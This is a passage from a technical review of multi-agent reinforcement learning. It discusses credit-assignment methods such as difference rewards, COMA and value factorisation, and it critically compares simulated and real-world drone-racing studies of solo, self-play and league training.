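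The noise that a shared reward adds to each agent's learning signal can be manageable in small teams. Independent PPO did well with a shared reward in the StarCraft benchmark described earlier. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained groups of up to nine language-model agents on one shared reward, without estimating individual contributions. They used large batches, which reduce noise directly by averaging over more experience.

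### Free-riding and lazy agents

An agent free-rides when it benefits from the others' work without contributing. If w is below the threshold, free-riding is its best choice. In the ten-agent example with w = 0.5, helping lowers an agent's mixed reward by 0.4, while an agent that doesn't help still receives part of what the others' help produces.

With a fully shared reward, an agent gains nothing by withholding useful work, but it may still learn to do nothing because it cannot detect how much its work contributes. Researchers call such an agent lazy. Suppose a team of two earns 10 points if at least one member completes a job, and their successes are independent. If neither can do the job yet, an agent that learns to succeed 90% of the time adds 9 points on average. If its partner already succeeds 90% of the time, the same skill raises the team's success rate from 90% to 99% and adds only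 0.9 points.

A beginner may even lower the team's reward. If it succeeds 5% of the time and its attempts interfere with its partner, cutting the partner's success rate to 80%, the team's average reward is 8.1 instead of 9. Training then teaches the beginner to stay idle, although it could have become useful with practice.

Idleness can be the right choice, however. In Commons Harvest, a single agent collected more apples than seven agents trained with shared rewards collected together. Willis and colleagues point out that all seven would have been better off sharing the rewards of one harvester while the other six stayed in an empty corner.

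They also compared degrees of sharing in agents that had previously trained alone. In both Commons Harvest and Clean Up, agents did best when they shared just enough reward to remove the dilemma, and less well with a full team reward. Willis and colleagues suggest that the larger individual part of the reward makes credit assignment easier and lazy agents less likely. This explanation fits the noise argument, but they did not test it. In their main experiment, the totals did not differ significantly between the minimum sharing needed to remove the dilemma and slightly higher degrees.

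### Difference rewards

Some methods keep the team's goal but try to give each agent a clearer signal about its own part. Wolpert and Tumer proposed difference rewards in 2001. If G is the team reward, agent i receives

$$D_i=G(\text{all agents})-G(\text{all agents except } i).$$

Suppose three warehouse robots, A, B and C, earn one point for each parcel they deliver. If A is absent, B picks up some of A's parcels and delivers 10.

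| Situation | A delivers | B delivers | C delivers | Team total | Total without A | A's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 6 | 6 | 8 | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| A takes a shortcut that blocks B | 9 | 2 | 8 | 19 | 18 | 1 |
| C has a busy day | 6 | 6 | 13 | 25 | 23 | 2 |

An individual reward would encourage A to take the shortcut, because it raises A's own deliveries from 6 to 9. But the shortcut lowers both the team total and A's difference reward by 1. On C's busy day, a shared reward would give A 5 extra points that it did nothing to earn, while A's difference reward would stay at 2.

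The difference reward stays aligned with the team's goal because A's actions cannot change the total computed without A, so any change in A's behaviour changes D and G by the same amount. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, prove a more general version for agents that choose actions probabilistically. Subtracting any baseline leaves the expected policy update unchanged if the agent's own output carries no information about that baseline. Because an agent's action probabilities always sum to one, a baseline that is the same for every action pushes some probabilities up and others down by amounts that cancel on average. Such a signal can therefore improve on a shared reward only by reducing noise.

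Other ways of assigning individual credit can change the goal. A rule that rewards only the selected agent, for example, trains agents to be selected, whether or not this helps the team. In one of Ben-Gal and Tong's examples, two agents each propose an answer, and a selection mechanism picks agent 1's answer 80% of the time. If both answers are correct, the team receives a reward of 1 with or without agent 1, so agent 1's difference reward is 0. Rewarding only the selected agent gives agent 1 an average of 0.8 and lowers agent 2's average by the same amount.

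In the additive model above, the difference reward reduces to the agent's own term and removes all the noise from the others, so the number of trials needed falls from 12,800 back to 128. But this works only if the calculation without agent i keeps the other agents' actions and chance events the same. Comparing the result with a fresh run would nearly double the variance, because the second run adds its own noise. The method therefore requires either the formula for the team reward or a simulator that can replay the same events with one agent removed. The team must also be able to operate without that agent, which it can't do if each agent in a chain depends on the previous one's output.

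Difference rewards need not add up to the team reward. If two robots must lift a crate together to earn 10, removing either one reduces the total to 0, so each has a difference reward of 10 and the two sum to 20. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that no fixed number per agent can account for the value of every possible group unless the agents do not interact. Difference rewards are therefore a poor way to divide up a payment, but they remain valid training signals.

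### Counterfactual baselines

A counterfactual baseline keeps the agent in the team and asks how its action compares with what it would usually have done. The best-known version is COMA, which Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. A critic learns to estimate the team's return, Q, from the state and everyone's actions. The advantage for agent i is

$$A_i=Q(s,a_i,a_{-i})-\sum_{a'}\pi^i(a')\,Q(s,a',a_{-i}),$$

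where $a_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions and $\pi^i(a')$ is the probability that agent i's policy gives to the alternative action $a'$. Suppose robot A takes its normal route 70% of the time and the shortcut 30%, and the critic has learned the totals of 20 and 19. The baseline is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 19 = 19.7. The normal route has an advantage of 0.3 and the shortcut one of −0.7. On C's busy day the totals become 25 and 24, and the advantages are the same.

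COMA needs no extra simulation, but its critic must be accurate for combinations of actions, including some the team has rarely tried. Each added agent multiplies the number of combinations. If the critic overrates the shortcut, COMA will make A more likely to take it. A safer variant subtracts the baseline from the observed reward, so errors in the baseline add noise but do not change the average direction of learning.

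Ben-Gal and Tong divide the noise in this safer kind of signal into three parts: a minimum that no such baseline can remove, the baseline's distance from the best one, and the error in estimating it. A badly estimated contribution can therefore be noisier than the plain team reward. In their training experiments, teams of nine agents learned faster from a contribution signal than from a shared reward, but there was no clear difference with three agents.

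### Value factorisation

Value factorisation methods learn one joint value for the team, built from a separate value for each agent. In the simplest version, value decomposition networks, the joint value is a sum:

$$Q_{\text{team}}=Q_1+Q_2+\dots+Q_N.$$

Training adjusts all the parts together until their sum predicts the team's return. After training, each agent picks the action with the highest value in its own part, and these choices together maximise the sum. QMIX allows more complicated combinations than a sum, as long as raising one agent's value never lowers the team's value.

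These methods need only the team reward, but they assume that an agent can rank its actions without knowing what the others are doing. This assumption fails in the climbing game, where A is the best reply to A and the worst reply to B. A sum of per-agent values, fitted to all nine cells with equal weight, ranks each agent's actions by their average reward against a partner who chooses at random. Both agents then choose C and earn 5 instead of 11.

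Yang and Liu argue that noise from other agents still grows with team size in all three families of methods, because the methods extract individual credit from the shared return. This claim is too general, since an exact difference reward removes that noise completely in the additive model. It is more plausible when a method must estimate each agent's contribution from noisy team results.

Their own method, DG-PG, adds a signal from outside the team reward. In many engineered systems, a mathematical model can describe an efficient state, such as a balanced load across servers. DG-PG calculates whether each agent's action moves the system towards that state and adds the result to the usual policy update. Yang and Liu prove that, with the right weighting, the variance no longer grows with the number of agents. The proof assumes that each part of the system changes only by a limited amount per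 step, that the efficient state does not depend on the agents' policies, and that moving towards it always improves the team's return.

In a simulated task of assigning computing jobs to servers, DG-PG and two forms of PPO performed similarly with two agents. With ten agents, DG-PG scored −9.7 and both forms of PPO scored about −29, even though PPO trained for 2.5 times as many episodes. Some of DG-PG's advantage may come from the engineering knowledge built into its model, not just from lower noise, and the method provides no benefit where no such model exists.

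## Simulated drone races between agents trained alone and agents trained with rivals

Drone races can show what agents gain from training with others when they don't share a reward. Geles and colleagues at the University of Zurich and Pasumarti and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania both rewarded each drone individually. Any benefit of joint training in these races therefore came from experience with other drones, or from reward terms that matter only when other drones are present.

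### What the Zurich drones earned

At each step, a Zurich drone's reward is

$$r_t=r_t^{\text{progress}}-r_t^{\text{rotation}}-r_t^{\text{proximity}}+r_t^{\text{rank}}.$$

The progress term gives the drone one point for every metre it gets closer to the next gate. A drone that laps the 75-metre track in 4.96 seconds flies at about 15 metres a second. It makes 50 decisions a second, so it covers about 0.3 metres and earns about 0.3 points per decision. The rotation term subtracts 0.005 times the drone's rate of turn. At 10 radians a second, or about one and a half full turns a second, it subtracts 0.05 points per decision.

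The rank term depends on race position. In a field of N drones it is

$$r_t^{\text{rank}}=0.01\,\frac{N-(\text{rank}_t-1)}{N},$$

so in a four-drone race the leader gets 0.01 a step and the last drone 0.0025. Over a whole lap the difference adds up to about 1.9 points, compared with about 75 points for progress. A drone trained on this reward has a strong reason to fly fast and only a weak one to be ahead of anybody.

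The proximity term applies only when the nearest rival is less than 20 centimetres away, twice the collision radius of 10 centimetres. If v is the drone's speed in metres per second and d its distance from that rival in metres, the penalty is

$$r_t^{\text{proximity}}=(0.01\,v+1)\,e^{-7(d-0.1)/0.1}.$$

At 15 metres a second, this is about 0.001 points at a distance of 20 centimetres, 0.03 at 15 centimetres and 1.15 at 10 centimetres. It outweighs the reward for progress only within about 12 centimetres.

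A drone that collides with another loses a further point, plus a small amount that grows with speed. The total is less than it earns in a tenth of a second of racing. Most of what it loses in a crash is the reward it would have earned if the episode had continued. With a discount factor of 0.985, future rewards of 0.3 points a step are worth 0.3/(1 − 0.985) = 20 points, and a drone that crashes usually loses all of them. A drone that trains among others can therefore learn to keep clear of them even when very little of its reward depends directly on them.

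Geles and colleagues also varied the coefficient that multiplies speed in the proximity term and in the penalty for hitting another drone. Lower values made league-trained drones faster but riskier, and higher values made them safer but slower, so a designer can trade speed for safety through the reward. At the chosen value of 0.01, four copies of the same policy completed just over 89% of the race on average. The bracket also contains a constant 1, so some penalty remains even when the coefficient is zero, and the experiment does not show how the drones would fly without any proximity penalty.

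### How the league drones trained

A racing drone may face one rival or seven, and the rivals have no natural order, but an ordinary neural network needs a fixed-length list of inputs in which each place always has the same meaning. Geles and colleagues therefore added an encoder based on attention, a method by which a network learns how much weight to give each item in a set. The encoder compares each of four learned queries with every rival's relative position and velocity, and produces a weighted summary for each query. The summaries have the same length however many rivals there are, and they don't change if the rivals are listed in a different order. The networks that receive them also have a memory, so a drone can take account of how a rival has been moving.

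To test how much the encoder mattered, Geles and colleagues trained another set of league drones without it. These drones received the rivals' data as one long list that had room for ten opponents, with zeros in the unused places. They crashed into gates more often than into each other, and the team judged them worse overall than drones trained alone. Practice with a varied league was therefore not enough on its own, because badly presented information about rivals had made the drones worse at basic flying.

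Training also followed a curriculum, a planned increase in difficulty. It began with the opponents hidden and the gates at twice their final size. Most early episodes started from points around the track, and only 5% from the starting line. The share from the starting line later rose to 95%, so the crowded start became common only once a drone could already fly the course.

In league-play, a quarter of the opponents came from the fixed pool. If every drone in that pool was equally likely to be chosen, about one opponent in twenty was a solo-trained drone that could not observe the others. Among the learner's own copies, numbered from oldest to newest, the probability of choosing copy $k$ was proportional to $k^{0.9}$. By the end of training, the newest of the 55 or so copies was about 37 times as likely to be chosen as the oldest, and roughly three quarters of the copies chosen came from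 the second half of training. The learner therefore faced mostly strong opponents but still practised against weak ones.

A league run took about 200 million steps, or 27 hours on a single graphics card, not counting the time to train the pool.

### Races between different kinds of drone

For their largest test, Geles and colleagues took four policies from each of the five training methods (the fifth is league-play without the encoder). They drew 1,000 line-ups of four from these 20 policies and ran each line-up 64 times from different starting positions, for a total of 64,000 races. The table shows these results alongside those of a second test, in which every drone in a race ran the same policy.

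| Training method | Average lap, mixed races | Race completion, mixed races | Four copies of one policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4.93 s | Failed to finish most races | 85% chance of a collision at the first gate |
| Independent PPO | 5.02 s | Better than alone | About 60% completion |
| Fictitious self-play | 5.06 s | About 80% | About 90% completion |
| League-play | 4.96 s | Highest of all | About 90% completion |

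In the mixed races, self-play made drones much safer than solo training did, but 0.13 seconds a lap slower. Adding the pool of other policies recovered most of that time and also improved completion. League-trained drones rarely finished last. The lap times may make the solo drones look slightly faster than they are, because a drone that crashes at the first gate has no lap time to average, and one that survives while its rivals collide has fewer drones to avoid.

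For every method that used the encoder, most crashes were between drones, and only a small part of the failures came from hitting a gate or wall. The drones trained alone had learned the track very well.

These results are less certain than the number of races makes them look. Geles and colleagues ran 64,000 races, which removes nearly all the effect of chance in starting positions, but they included only four policies for each method. Differences of a few hundredths of a second between methods could partly reflect which policies they happened to include.

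The line-ups may also have favoured league-play. Its learner had already trained against earlier versions of itself, and against solo-trained drones and independent learners, which were two of the five kinds of policy in the test. The drones trained by fictitious self-play had trained only against their own kind. League-play did race against some policies it had not trained with, the self-play drones and those without the encoder, but part of its lead could still come from having practised against other kinds of policy in the test.

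### Races between copies

That objection applies less to the races between copies of the same policy, because league-trained drones don't race against solo-trained drones or independent learners in them. Geles and colleagues ran these races with one to eight drones, using four policies per method and 64 races for each policy.

The drones start a metre apart on an arc, all the same distance from a gate 1.5 metres wide. Copies of a solo-trained policy therefore reach the gate almost together, which makes this a harsh test for solo training. If the drones had started one after another, a second apart, they would probably have collided far less often, though a fast drone could still have hit a slower one later.

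Independent learners had low completion because of the conventions described earlier. Fictitious self-play and league-play did about equally well with four copies. League-play did better than fictitious self-play as the number of drones grew, although its own completion fell to 56%, or about 12 of the 21 gates, with eight drones, twice as many as in any training race. Geles and colleagues suggest that self-play drones had too little experience of the reckless flying that solo-trained opponents bring to a league. No such opponents took part in these races, so league-play's advantage suggests that varied practice taught a more general skill than how to avoid particular rivals.

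Averaged over all the field sizes, 77.99% of solo-trained drones crashed, compared with 23.30% of league-trained drones. The difference is

$$77.99-23.30=54.69$$

percentage points. In relative terms, league-play removed 54.69/77.99, or about 70%, of the crashes. Geles and colleagues give the reduction as 50% in their abstract and as "over 50%" in the text, which understates the relative improvement. Neither figure describes a typical race, however, because the average gives a drone flying alone and a field of eight a place in the same total.

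Geles and colleagues took a moment from a recorded race, kept the rivals where they were, and computed the critic's estimate of the learner's return from other positions. The estimates were low close to each rival and along the path that rival was about to fly. The critic had evidently learned to associate a rival's motion with later losses. This is indirect evidence of how the drone makes decisions, because the critic helps train the policy but does not fly the drone.

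### Which ingredient helped?

Solo training and league-play differ in several ways, so the gap between their results shows that the changes help in combination, but not how much each contributes. The more controlled comparison, between fictitious self-play and league-play, supports the use of varied opponents, at least for drones that already have the other parts of the method. The comparison between independent learning and fictitious self-play is harder to interpret because two things change at once. The learner's three rivals are frozen instead of learning at the same time, and it faces many versions of them instead of only the latest.

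In both of the safer methods, only one drone learned at a time, so it would be misleading to call the result a success for agents learning together. The method in which four drones learned at once produced policies that did badly against copies of themselves.

Some useful comparisons are missing from the Zurich results. One would train a drone only against fixed, solo-trained drones, to show how much of the benefit comes from having any opponents at all. Another would give a solo-trained drone a separate collision-avoidance program. If that drone finished as many races as the jointly trained drones, at the same speed, joint training would be convenient but unnecessary, which the current results don't rule out.

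### Paying for progress or for winning

Pasumarti and colleagues focused more on the reward. The progress reward they tested with and without a rival is dense, meaning the drone earns it at every step as it gets closer to the next gate. Most racing drones earn this kind of reward. A drone earns a sparse reward only when something important happens.

The sparse reward gives a drone 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing one behind and 50 for completing a lap first. It also penalises commands for fast rotations, with a weight of 0.15 for roll and pitch and 0.05 for yaw. A drone loses 2 points for a crash that ends the flight and 0.1 a step for lesser contact. Both tracks require six gate passes a lap, so before penalties a drone that leads throughout earns 6 × 10 + 50 = 110 points a lap, while one that follows throughout earns 30. In the Zurich races, by contrast, leading a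 four-drone race instead of coming last raises the reward for a lap by only about 2.5%.

The dense reward with a rival had an extra term that gave the drone points for every metre it gained on the rival, whenever the rival was less than 10 metres ahead or 5 metres behind. In both set-ups with a rival, two drones learned at the same time by independent PPO, and Pasumarti and colleagues kept the one that had earned more reward in training. They therefore had two policies to choose from, whereas solo training produces only one.

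In the first test, the solo-trained drones flew without opponents. A run counted as a success if the drone completed three laps, and each figure below comes from 50 runs.

| Track | Dense reward: success | Dense reward: average lap | Sparse reward: success | Sparse reward: average lap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemniscate (a figure of eight) | 100% | 4.76 s | 100% | 5.29 s |
| Lemniscate with obstacles | 0% | None completed | 98% | 5.72 s |
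| Complex | 98% | 5.68 s | 94% | 6.42 s |
| Complex with obstacles | 0% | None completed | 0% | 10.08 s |

The dense reward produced drones that were faster on clear tracks but failed among obstacles. The obstacles forced a drone to move away from the next gate before it could reach it, and Pasumarti and colleagues argue that the progress reward discourages this. A drone that retreats two metres and then returns loses two points and gains them back, but the loss comes first. A beginner that crashes halfway round the obstacle learns only that retreating lost it points. On the complex track, the dense-reward drone did not complete a lap in any of its 50 runs, even though it never hit a gate or an obstacle.

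The drones received their own position on the track but could not observe the obstacles directly, so they had to learn where the obstacles were from experience. These results therefore provide little evidence about how the drones would handle obstacles that move or appear in new places.

### What a rival added

The drones then raced in pairs, 50 times per pairing on each version of the track. The sparse-reward drone trained with a rival won 91.17% of its races on average. It won all 50 against the solo-trained dense-reward drone on the clear lemniscate track, and 42 of 50 on the clear complex track. Its lowest win rates on the lemniscate track were 62% against the solo-trained sparse-reward drone and 66% against the dense-reward drone trained with a rival. Pasumarti and colleagues attribute these largely to opponents that flew into it or behaved in ways it had not encountered in training.

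The 91.17% average covers three opponents on four versions of the track, so the eight pairings not listed above must have averaged nearly 98%. Many of those were on tracks with obstacles, where the dense-reward drones could not complete a lap. Beating a drone that cannot finish a lap proves little about racing, so the wins on clear tracks are better evidence of how well the drone deals with a capable opponent.

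A drone trained alone with the sparse reward never completed three laps of the complex track with obstacles. A drone trained with the same reward formula and a rival won most of its races there. On this track, the rival seems to have helped the drone learn the course itself, not just how to handle an opponent.

A likely reason is that the sparse reward gives a drone flying alone little incentive to fly fast. It collects the bonuses for leading however slowly it flies, and only discounting favours speed. When it has a competitor, up to 80 points a lap depend on who leads. The trained drone's behaviour fits this explanation. On the complex track, it averaged 5.9 metres a second against an active rival, with a top speed of 9.9. When the rival had crashed, it slowed to an average of 5.3 and a top speed of 8.7, since the bonuses were now certain and extra speed only added risk.

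Training with a rival and adding an overtaking term to the dense progress reward produced a drone that often lost more races than the one trained alone on progress, and that still failed among obstacles. Pasumarti and colleagues suspect that two dense terms are hard to balance and that training settled on a poor compromise. Their design can't confirm this, because the rival and the overtaking term were introduced together and either could have caused the worse results. Training a version with a rival and only the progress reward would have separated the two effects.

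The sparse comparison is closer to a clean test, but it measures the combined effect of training with another drone in the air and having an incentive to beat it.

The two studies measured success differently, which may explain why training with rivals under a dense reward clearly helped drones in the Zurich study but harmed them in the Pennsylvania study. Geles and colleagues, in Zurich, looked mainly at whether drones finished, and their solo-trained drones still won the most races. Pasumarti and colleagues, in Pennsylvania, counted wins. The training also differed. The Zurich drones faced varied, frozen opponents and received almost no reward for rank, while the Pennsylvania drone learned against a single partner and received an overtaking reward in addition to the dense one. In each study, the most successful drones did well at roughly what they were rewarded for, which was covering distance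 without a crash in Zurich and getting ahead in Pennsylvania.

The Pennsylvania winners were also independent learners, the type that did badly against copies of themselves in Zurich. But they faced only one opponent at a time, which leaves more room at a gate, and they were never tested against copies of themselves, so their high win rates are not evidence that independent learning avoids the problem. In three training runs, the two drones' rewards rose and fell as each overtook the other, though every run ended with competitive policies. In later races between real drones, the winning policy had more trouble against an unfamiliar opponent.

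### Learning to fly before learning to race

In two smaller studies, drones learn to fly before they race opponents. *Curriculum-Based Iterative Self-Play for Scalable Multi-Drone Racing* (Akgün, 2025) describes a method called CRUISE. A drone first trains through five stages, in which the target speed rises from 1 to 10 metres a second, the gates require more precision, and collisions at first incur a penalty and later end the run. It then races frozen copies of itself. Whenever it beats them often enough, copies of its newest version replace them all.

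The comparison drone, called VANILLA, trained only on the hardest stage. Success here means a run without a collision.

| Track and number of drones | CRUISE | VANILLA |
|---|---|---|
| Ring, 2 | 100% | 50% |
| Ring, 3 | 91.3% | 0% |
| Ring, 4 | 93.5% | 0% |
| Figure of eight, 2 | 98% | 100% |
| Figure of eight, 3 | 98% | 43.3% |
| Figure of eight, 4 | 97% | 30% |

CRUISE was also much faster, lapping the two-drone ring in about 13 seconds, compared with VANILLA's 21. These results are good evidence for the curriculum, which Geles and colleagues used in Zurich but did not test separately. They do not show whether practice with rivals helps, because Akgün did not race a drone that had completed the five stages without ever meeting an opponent. CRUISE may also have had more practice overall, since its five stages total 40 million steps, half of them in the last stage.

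*SPIRAL* (Akgün, 2025) compares training with and without self-play, using the same network and reward. The reward covers progress, collisions, alignment with the next gate and lap time, but gives nothing for beating an opponent. In two-drone races, drones trained by self-play lapped in 13.7 seconds and finished without a collision 69% of the time, while those trained without it lapped in 16.3 seconds and finished without a collision 80% of the time. With four drones, self-play had the higher success rate, at 56% compared with 31%.

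Each success rate comes from 50 runs. If the runs are independent, the 11-point gap between 69% and 80% could easily be chance, while the 25-point gap with four drones probably is not. The safest method in both races was a planner rather than a learned policy. It repeatedly computes its best response to its opponents' expected paths. It succeeded in 81% of runs with two drones and 62% with four, and its laps took just over 14 seconds. This planner is a serious alternative to joint training in this simulator, although the CRUISE drones were almost twice as fast as Akgün's version of it.

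The SPIRAL drones trained without self-play were slow even by the standards of their own study, whereas solo training in Zurich produced the fastest drones. This suggests that the SPIRAL baseline had not learned to fly as well as it could, so self-play may have improved general flying skill as well as the ability to deal with traffic. Akgün calls the four-drone stage team racing, but acknowledges that each drone still maximises its own reward and that any teamwork is a by-product.

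### The price of keeping clear

Drones can also train together without competing. In *Dashing for the Golden Snitch* (2024), Wang, Zhou and colleagues trained two or three drones to fly the same course as fast as possible while avoiding each other. They define the goal as minimising the group's average travel time, but they reward each drone individually. A drone earns points for its own progress and loses points when it closes in on another drone, losing more the faster it approaches. The reward doesn't depend on which drone is ahead. All the drones learn one policy with a centralised critic.

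On five tracks, two drones completed three laps together in at least 98.6% of trials. With three drones, the success rate fell to between 63.2% and 89.2%. Laps also took 13% to 28% longer with two drones than with one on the same track, and 31% to 61% longer with three. League-trained drones in Zurich were safer and only 0.6% slower, but that figure compares drones in the same races, not a crowded track with an empty one.

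Some of the delay arose because Wang and colleagues increased the safety radius around each drone from 10 to 16 centimetres when they went from two drones to three, so the drones had to leave wider gaps. On a larger course, five drones trained with the same method reached 27.1 metres a second, with a success rate of 83.8%. Wang and colleagues did not fly several solo-trained drones together on these tracks, so their figures measure how much time drones lose by keeping clear of each other, but not how many crashes joint training prevents. They leave team rewards for tasks such as flying in formation to future work.

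## Trials with real drones, robots and cars

Geles et al. and Pasumarti et al. trained their drones entirely in simulation, then flew them in indoor arenas without further training. The Zurich team flew only 18 real races with more than one drone, compared with 64,000 races in its largest simulated test.

### League-trained drones against a champion

The Zurich drones weighed 220 grams each and reached 22 metres per second. In nine races they raced Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss national champion, who flew the same hardware. In the other races, copies of one league-trained policy raced each other.

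| Type of race | Who flew | Races | Flights | Race completion | Best finishing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | League-trained drone | 13 | 13 | 100% | 16.07 s |
| Alone | Schaepper | 10 | 10 | 100% | 17.11 s |
| Two drones | League-trained drones | 3 | 6 | 100% | 16.31 s |
| Three drones | League-trained drones | 3 | 9 | 100% | 16.17 s |
| Four drones | League-trained drones | 3 | 12 | 90.87% | 16.81 s |
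| One drone and the pilot | League-trained drone | 5 | 5 | 100% | 16.28 s |
| One drone and the pilot | Schaepper | 5 | 5 | 53.33% | 17.09 s |
| Three drones and the pilot | League-trained drones | 4 | 12 | 91.67% | 16.64 s |
| Three drones and the pilot | Schaepper | 4 | 4 | 58.33% | 25.78 s |

Geles and colleagues count one flight per drone, so the 12 flights with four drones come from only three races. In those races the drones passed 229 of a possible 252 gates (91%). Four copies also completed about 90% in simulation, which suggests that the simulator reproduces the main difficulties of a crowded race fairly well. But one collision can end two flights, so these 12 flights provide less evidence than 12 independent ones would.

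The results table includes no solo-trained drones, so these races show that league-play transfers from the simulator to real aircraft, but not that it beats solo training there. A few more flights would have been enough for a rough check. If four solo-trained drones do collide at the first gate 85% of the time, the chance of three races without such a collision is 0.15³, or about 0.3%.

The five duels look more decisive than they are. Schaepper passed 56 of 105 gates, so he must have failed to finish at least three times, while the drone always finished. But if a drone crashes out of a share p of its races, it will finish five in a row with probability (1 − p)⁵. That probability falls to 5% only when

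$$p=1-0.05^{1/5}\approx 0.45.$$

The one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the drone's crash rate is about 45%. To bring the bound below 5%, the drone would have to finish 59 races in a row. In one of the five duels, it touched the pilot's drone in mid-air but completed the race.

The duels that Geles and colleagues ran may have tested little interaction, because Schaepper was usually behind and a drone in front has little chance of hitting its only opponent. They raise the same objection to the races of Swift, an earlier Zurich drone that trained alone and beat champion pilots, since Swift led from start to finish in every race it completed.

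He seems to have fallen behind mostly at the start. When each flew alone, his best first lap was 1.09 seconds slower than the drone's, and his best time for all three laps was 1.04 seconds slower, though the best times may come from different flights. From a flying start, his best lap took 5.19 seconds and the drone's took 5.10. Schaepper said that falling behind early pushes a pilot to take riskier lines. His attempts to catch up often ended with him hitting a gate or losing control.

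In the four races between three drones and the pilot, Schaepper, no drone touched him. In one race two of the drones hit each other, which let him finish second, the only time he finished ahead of any of them. The drones missed 21 of their 252 gates, about as many as two drones would miss if they collided halfway through a race.

The drones also had better information than the pilot. A motion-capture system of 42 cameras tracked every aircraft up to 400 times a second, and each drone received the position and velocity of all its rivals. Schaepper had the video from his own drone's camera. Geles and colleagues added noise to the drones' measurements during training and sometimes withheld the data on rivals, but they accept that drones flying by camera would compete under more comparable conditions. The gap between 100% and 53.33% therefore reflects not just training but also sensing, the start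 and a human's willingness to take risks when losing.

### The wake of another drone

A smaller Zurich experiment isolates the effect of downwash, the stream of air that a drone's propellers push downwards, which disturbs any drone that flies through it. Solo training never includes this disturbance, and joint training includes it only if the simulator models it.

Geles and colleagues flew two drones in circles with a radius of 3 metres, one half a metre above the other. Training rewarded a constant speed of 2.5 metres a second. The upper drone could not observe the lower one, so it did not react to it. The lower drone could observe the upper one and started either 0.1 or 0.5 seconds behind it, which at that speed is about 25 centimetres or 1.25 metres. It also flew alone for comparison. The team tested one policy trained with simulated downwash and one trained without it, and flew each configuration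 15 times.

The policy trained without downwash flew steadily when alone, but its altitude varied when it followed the other drone. After the longer delay it also drifted further and further behind. The policy trained with downwash sped up, overtook the upper drone and held a steady height in front of it, even though its reward penalised any departure from the set speed.

Both policies could observe the other drone, but only one had trained with downwash, so the difference must come from that training. Observing the other drone was of limited use without it. The experiment does not show how many crashes the downwash model prevents in a race, where drones fly several times as fast and one rarely stays above another for long.

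### A bad opponent and a better drone's crashes

The Pennsylvania drones were much smaller, at 32 grams, and also relied on motion capture. Pasumarti and colleagues measured how much a policy's behaviour changes between the simulator and reality. Average speed differed by 0.76 metres a second for the drone trained alone on the dense progress reward, and by 0.43 for the drone trained with a rival on the sparse reward. They report this as a 44.7% smaller gap, although the printed speeds work out at about 43%. The drone trained with a rival also crashed less often and was the only one to complete the real lemniscate track with obstacles.

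Pasumarti and colleagues suspect that a rival works like a deliberately difficult form of domain randomisation. In ordinary domain randomisation, the designer varies the simulator's physical properties, such as a drone's mass or drag, so that the policy tolerates errors in the model. A rival might have a similar effect by forcing the drone into awkward positions it would never reach alone. This explanation is plausible but untested. The comparison rests on three races per track and changes both the reward and the presence of a rival. A solo-trained drone with the sparse reward also flew in the real races, and its speed gap could have helped to separate the effects of the two changes, but Pasumarti and colleagues do not report it.

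On the lemniscate track without obstacles, each of the four policies raced each of the others three times. The drone trained with a rival on the sparse reward did better than the drone trained alone on the dense reward when they raced each other. But their average win rates over all opponents were equal, because of three draws against the drone trained with a rival on the dense reward.

That opponent had transferred badly to the real world and consistently lost to the others. The better drone still crashed in all three of their races, which made up a third of its races in this test. It crashed twice when it had a clear lead and once at the start, when both drones rushed for the central gate. Pasumarti and colleagues attribute the crashes to behaviour their policy had not encountered in training.

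The policy had learned with a single partner that improved alongside it. Training against a league of varied opponents, as in the Zurich work, is a natural remedy for this weakness, but the Zurich flights did not test it because the real drones raced only copies of themselves and one expert pilot. A few races against a deliberately poor flyer would be more informative than more races against a good one.

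On the complex track, the sparse-reward drone trained with a rival won two of its three races against the solo-trained dense-reward drone, and the third ended in a collision. If two drones were equally good and never drew, each would have a 50% chance of winning at least two races out of three, so the Pennsylvania flights are more useful for showing how a policy fails than for ranking the training methods.

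Competition can also teach agents to obstruct each other. In one real race, a drone with a narrow lead took a wide line into a gate and forced its rival to the outside, where the rival hit the frame. The reward encourages blocking because only the drone that crashes is penalised. Blocking is a sensible tactic in a race, but a warehouse robot that learned it from joint training would be worse for its neighbours than one that took no account of them.

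### MonoRace and the races in Abu Dhabi

A drone that trained alone beat three former world champions at a public championship in Abu Dhabi on 11 and 12 April 2025. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, October 2026) describes the system, which Delft University of Technology entered. The drone carried one camera and a motion sensor, and the organisers allowed no motion capture. It reached about 100 kilometres an hour on a track with 11 gates.

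The team used PPO to train its policy in a simulation of a single drone, with the aim of completing the track as fast as possible. Guido de Croon, a member of the team, described the simulation in Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* as "a stripped-down, pure physics simulator". A separate image-processing component gave the policy the drone's position, and nothing in the system detected other drones.

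This blindness did no harm in the knockout tournament against the pilots. In each heat, one drone raced one pilot over two laps. The drone finished its quarter-final in 17.18 seconds and its semi-final in 16.59, and neither opponent has a recorded finishing time. The official table gives no time for either side in the final. The drone's last two opponents did finish other heats, one in 19.71 seconds at best and the other in 20.74.

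A drone that is three seconds faster over two laps soon leaves its opponent behind but does not gain enough to lap them, so after the start only the pilot has another drone to avoid. The tournament therefore tested fast flight with modest sensors well, but it was a weak test of how a solo-trained drone behaves among others. The missing times also mean that the drone never beat a pilot who completed the course in the same heat.

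The same championship included a race in which four autonomous drones flew at once. The Delft drone took off first and flew more than twice as fast as the slowest of the others, so it soon had to lap them. It flew into another team's drone and came third. Bahnam and colleagues attribute this to the Delft drone being unable to detect and avoid other drones. TII Racing, the team of Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, won the race, according to the organisers' release on Business Wire.

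The entrants differed greatly in speed. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) reports a top speed of 43.2 kilometres an hour for another entrant in the time trial, less than half the Delft drone's. In a duel, a drone with such an advantage pulls away from its opponent, but in a longer race with several drones it catches up with the slower ones from behind. If it cannot see them, flying faster puts it in more danger. The cause of the crash is clear enough, but a single race cannot show how often this would happen.

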